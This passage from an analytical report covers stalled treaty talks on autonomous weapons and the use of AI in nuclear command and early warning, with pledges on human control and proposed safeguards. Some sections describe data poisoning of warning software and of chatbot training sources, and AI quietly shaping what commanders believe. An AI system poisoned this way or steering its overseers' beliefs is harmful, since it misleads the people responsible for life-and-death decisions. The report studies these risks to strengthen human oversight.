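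The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few governments there openly oppose action on autonomous weapons. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025, 156 states in its disarmament committee backed a text urging the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation," according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty. These resolutions are not binding, and a government could vote for them while preferring a weak agreement.

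Fewer states supported moving to negotiations, but the number was growing. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) counted just over 40 at the start of a week of talks in March 2026 and more than 70 by the end. In October an Irish-led group of 50 states, including France and Germany, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a treaty within a year.

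Russia, the United States and Israel resisted any timetable for binding rules. The United States preferred to leave controls to each state, in line with existing humanitarian law. Britain stayed out of the Irish group. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) summarizes these positions from Guardian reporting.

ACA supported binding law in the talks. According to its 2024 brief, it was one of many organizations and governments that submitted proposals for constant human oversight and automatic shutdown to the CCW's group of experts and to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

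The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September, and the parties met in November to decide what to do with it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate shrank. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but the sequence is informative:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
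2. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark text in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate."
3. During Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements."
4. Around two in the morning, the text was down to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions.
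5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the prohibitions had gone.

The parties agreed to develop an instrument by consensus, with a target of 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement," while activists complained of two more years of delay.

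The change of verb may matter less than it seems. The UN committee that produced the 2024 cybercrime treaty also had a mandate to "elaborate" one, but that mandate specified a convention. The CCW's mandate leaves the legal status of the result open and gives Russia and the United States a veto over it. Løvold concludes that serious governments must negotiate elsewhere. Governments did so to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The resulting treaties were strong, but the United States, Russia and China never joined them.

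### The case against a treaty

Opponents often begin with definitions. Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that people using the same words may be imagining anything from a cruise missile to a robot that decides for itself whom to kill. Some autonomous weapons are old and fairly uncontroversial. Since the 1980s, American forces have had Patriot batteries and shipboard guns that can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person can.

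States have narrowed this difficulty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the Pentagon's definition. ACA's oversight rule could also accommodate a Patriot battery, because its crew sits beside it. The shutdown rule works less well for a homing missile that has no radio link to lose. ACA would have to exempt such weapons or accept that its proposal would ban some that armies have used for decades.

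Verifying limits on autonomous weapons is probably harder than defining the weapons. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking, and no inspector could tell from the outside which setting its owner would use in wartime. Bugos's general answer, that even unverified agreements can prevent misunderstandings, applies only partly here, because an army that fears its enemy will cheat has a strong reason to prepare to do the same.

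That fear adds to the argument from military need. An army that keeps its drones on a radio link will lose them to jamming, and one that waits for human approval may be too slow against a swarm. Kimball replied in Italy that the leading military powers must not be allowed to delay binding rules any further. This expresses urgency but doesn't address how a commander should deal with jamming. ACA's own work offers a better reply. A weapon that hits the wrong target during a crisis between nuclear powers could harm its owner far more than losing a few drones would.

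The United States and Britain also hold that existing law is enough, since it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. Supporters of a treaty respond that the law governs the results of an attack but does not specify how much control a person must have over the machine. Another reply follows from the ACA brief, though Klare and Liang don't state it. A command post that serves both conventional and nuclear forces is a military target, so a drone could destroy it without breaking humanitarian law and still start a nuclear crisis.

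This reply is also an objection to much of what treaty supporters sought in Geneva. Klare and Liang complained in 2024 that the talks focused much less on nuclear risks than on violations of the law of war. One of the last drafts in November 2026 would have had states "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law, adding further rules only where appropriate. Even if Russia had accepted that draft, ACA would still have needed a separate rule to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces.

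## Human control over nuclear launch decisions and AI in nuclear command

Governments have made more commitments about nuclear weapons than about drones. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them. ACA supports this "human in the loop" principle, which requires a person to act before a weapon can be used, but calls it "necessary" but "insufficient" because faulty software could still mislead the person who gives the order.

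### What seven governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the pledges on human control. They differ most in how much of the process they cover. A narrow pledge covers only the decision to launch, while a broader one also covers the warnings, assessments and options a leader receives beforehand.

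| State | Main wording | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times (2022); joint paper with the US and France on "informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | The same joint paper, which France cited again in 2026 | Yes |
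| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only through a summit text it endorsed |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," agreed with the US (2024); humans take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons (2025) | No |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) | Unclear |

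The outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul uses the broader American, British and French wording. The fact sheet lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not remove the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress's wording is narrow, covering only what happens after the president has decided. Ordering a launch because of misleading information from a warning system would not violate the policy, as long as people carried out the order. In August 2024, while Congress was working on the bill, ACA asked its members to act on the issue in a campaign called *Keep a 'Human in the Loop' on Nuclear Weapons Decisions*.

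The executive branch's pledge on human control has become slightly looser. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 version leaves out those four words. The administration may not have intended any change, but a government could arguably satisfy the new version by having one person somewhere in the chain of information.

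There is no agreement on what the broader pledges require. The fact sheet borrows a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person in the loop selects the targets and authorizes the attack. This definition works for firing a missile but not for interpreting a warning. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer who reads a software summary of thousands of sensor readings is in the loop. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, as it correctly points out, the law doesn't define the phrase, though it may also have other motives.

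The narrow promise is also easy to make. Christopher Ford, who performed the duties of the under secretary of state for arms control in 2020, calls it "low-hanging fruit." In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he argues that leaders are unlikely to give a computer their most important power. AI Frontiers agrees, arguing that voters would punish a democratic leader who proposed doing so and that authoritarian rulers dislike delegating anything.

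Ford notes one partial exception, a Soviet system called Perimeter. It was apparently designed to launch the country's remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system had lost contact with the General Staff. As far as he knows, Russia still uses it.

### Why a person may not be enough

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind. ACA offers several reasons why a future officer might not do as well.

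One risk of using AI in nuclear warning systems is bad data. Nobody has records of a nuclear war for warning software to learn from, so developers would have to use simulations. In a 2024 Arms Control Association brief, Klare and Liang write that software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, a problem called overfitting. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a nuclear explosion meant only as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack.

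An enemy could also tamper with the data an AI system learns from, which is known as data poisoning. Klare and Liang add that a country might take reckless risks if it believed it had poisoned its enemy's software, even if the operation had failed. Ford reports that Russia has already planted false material about its war in Ukraine in sources that Western chatbots learn from. His example shows that governments attempt data poisoning, but not that they could do it to a nuclear network, because the data for a secret warning system would be much harder to reach than a Wikipedia page.

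Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. The best evidence comes from conventional war. Ford cites press reports that Israeli officers sometimes approved targets proposed by a program called Lavender without real scrutiny. He also cites a claim that an American operator using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, could approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which would cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

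Ford says he can't judge whether either system worked badly, and quick approvals may have been correct. An officer who knows that a mistake could kill millions may also be more careful.

An example with invented figures shows how much the bias could matter. Suppose warning software lets 1 in 1,000 false warnings through to an officer, who catches 99 percent of them. Then 1 in 100,000 gets past both. If the officer comes to trust the software and catches only 50 percent, 1 in 2,000 gets past both, which is 50 times as many even though the software is no worse.

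Better software could make up for the loss. If it let through only 1 in 100,000 false warnings and an officer caught half of those, 1 in 200,000 would get past both, which is safer than the original arrangement. But a false warning that gets past very good software is likely to look convincing to a person too, and an officer who almost never sees a false alarm gets little practice in recognizing one.

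In his speech in Italy, Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of key decisions and the plans behind them. He also worried about the menus of responses that software might write for a president during an attack. In his editorial in the Arms Control Association's magazine, he added that such menus could neglect "creative, human-centered solutions." For example, a president who sees six ways to retaliate may not think of calling the other side. Human planners can write bad menus too, so this argument holds only if software makes them narrower or harder to question.

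### Shanahan on what commanders believe

In a 2025 magazine article, Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's authority over nuclear forces and its exercise, from NC3, the means of exercising it. Command and control includes planning, monitoring events, making decisions and directing the forces. AI in a radar network, which is part of NC3, could give a president wrong facts, while AI in planning could give the president poor options even when the facts are right.

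Much of the danger lies outside both launch decisions and the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems themselves. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, Shanahan writes, and a huge number of other military networks feed or could feed into them. For example, an intelligence analyst might use a chatbot to summarize reports of enemy troop movements, and an error in the summary could pass through a briefing into a threat assessment. A nuclear adviser could then read the assessment without knowing that AI had any part in it. Rules about launch authority would not prevent such an error, so Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

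Shanahan (2026) went further in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, delivered at ACA's September 2026 briefing. He said the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly acting on people's behalf. He warned of "epistemic capture," which he considers more insidious than automation bias. A commander can check one suspicious output against other sources, but that is much less useful if AI has shaped those sources too.

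Part of Shanahan's case is becoming outdated. In 2025 he called language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions, and Kimball repeated the phrase in July 2026, but models have improved a great deal since Shanahan wrote it. His concern about hidden influence still applies to better models, because people are more likely to use good software and less likely to check it.

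### How much AI is already there

Shanahan and Kimball seem to disagree about the facts. In September 2025 Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In August 2026 Kimball told members in an Arms Control Association (ACA) newsletter that nuclear-armed states "are rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations." ACA's fact sheet, reviewed a month earlier, says more cautiously that the integration "potentially" includes NC3.

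Part of the difference is scope. "Nuclear weapons operations" covers much more than the systems Shanahan meant, and he considered indirect integration almost certain. Adm. Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), gave Kimball some support in March 2026 when he told a House subcommittee that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission." But he described using AI to analyze and interpret large streams of data, and did not say that it was part of the launch procedure.

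Simpler forms of AI already operate in early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. These sensors are part of NC3, so Shanahan's statement was already out of date if AI is defined broadly.

In August 2026, Correll said the United States was modernizing NC3 while integrating AI and autonomous systems into its forces, Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reported. Kimball is therefore probably right about the direction the United States is taking. He offers little evidence for Russia and China, since all the officials he quotes on the subject are American.

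### Five remedies

ACA's most concrete proposal is a firebreak between warning and launch. A firebreak is a deliberate barrier, technical or procedural, that stops an AI output from leading to nuclear use without separate human action. Klare and Liang would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, so that a person has to carry results from one to the other. Kimball wants the separation to be physical.

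Such a barrier would prevent a software fault from leading directly to a launch. American procedures already put officers between the satellites and the president, so in the United States it would mainly protect that safeguard from later attempts to save time. It would not help if an officer believed a false warning and passed it on.

Klare and Liang also want the Pentagon to modernize NC3 without adding unnecessary software functions. They want the replacement systems to do what the old ones did, with the same layers of human oversight and better security and reliability. Complex software can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and removing a function later will be harder than leaving it out now.

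It is hard to decide what counts as unnecessary. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a separate organization from ACA, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A tool that helped an officer recognize a false alarm would be new but hardly unnecessary. In 2024, Klare and Liang considered it premature to rely on AI even for finding patterns in warning data, which suggests they would have excluded such a tool.

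Kimball would also ban AI from choosing targets, both in war plans and in "adaptive targeting," the selection of new targets during a nuclear war. Ford disagrees most clearly on this point, arguing that AI should be compared with what a president has now, a limited menu of prepared attacks and perhaps a few minutes to choose. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, staff would struggle to produce a new plan in time. Good software, he argues, could produce one and estimate how many civilians would die, allowing more moral judgment than the present system does.

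This argument is strong if a president is going to retaliate anyway, but weaker if having flexible options makes retaliation seem more acceptable. Kimball has long opposed efforts to make nuclear weapons more usable. Ford himself worries that hurried officials could become rubber stamps, and he considers AI-assisted conventional war more dangerous than AI in nuclear command.

A possible compromise would allow AI in planning done well before an attack but not in decisions made during one. Presenters at a workshop described by FAS (2025) were less worried about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure. Planners could use AI months ahead to draft alternatives or estimate casualties, then examine the results. Kimball's ban would rule out some of this work, although his arguments about haste apply mainly to decisions made during an attack.

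To hold governments to their promises, Kimball wants them to report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. In his September editorial, he also calls for independent audits. Neither text explains how auditors would get access to highly secret networks, or how other governments could trust their findings.

Kimball's proposed freeze on missile launchers and bombers is much easier to verify than limits on AI, because satellites can count many launchers and bombers but can't detect whether a program in a bunker recommends targets. Governments could at least inspect their own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews. They wouldn't reassure rivals, but they could find dangerous faults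 without revealing secrets to them.

The last proposal is to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Giving leaders more time to decide would help with haste, automation bias and poor sets of options, and it would not require an agreed definition of AI.

The usual objection is that a country that waits may lose its weapons. The United States has the least reason to fear this. Ford, who does not oppose deterrence, judges that neither Russia nor China can yet find American missile submarines at sea. Russia and China rely more on mobile launchers, and may be harder to persuade to wait if AI makes those launchers easier to find.

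### Turning the principle into rules

Through the Firebreaks project, ACA is trying to make such proposals more specific. Liang coordinates the project, with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network as partners. Planned tabletop exercises will test whether the policies would suit the United States. The partners will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there too. The European Leadership Network's description of the project does not yet include any results.

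The magazine has continued to cover the subject in two November features. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards." The other feature has almost the same title as Shanahan's speech, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*.

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding, but it covers more than the launch order and asks governments to explain how they will put the principle into practice. Kimball's reporting proposal builds on the resolution.

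At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia restated their pledges in national reports. The conference ended without a consensus document and failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), a feature in the October issue.

In July the Nobel laureates' meeting in Italy produced the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. It called on governments, AI developers, researchers and the international community "to act now." Kimball told ACA's members that the association had been saying the same for some time. The declaration does not commit any government to action, though it may add moral weight.

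Kimball's most immediate hope was for the United States and China to begin high-level talks on reducing nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. In his September editorial, he urged Trump and Xi Jinping to begin them at their summit in Washington that month. Shanahan also hoped that the two leaders would start turning the 2024 agreement into practical measures.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after the September summit. The channel could help if a malfunctioning system caused a crisis, and the dialogue could cover nuclear command if both governments wanted it to.

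The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

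Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 understanding because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker, since both governments put the earlier one in writing, and "involved" could mean very little. Still, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Perry World House is starting a project to identify measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington might accept.
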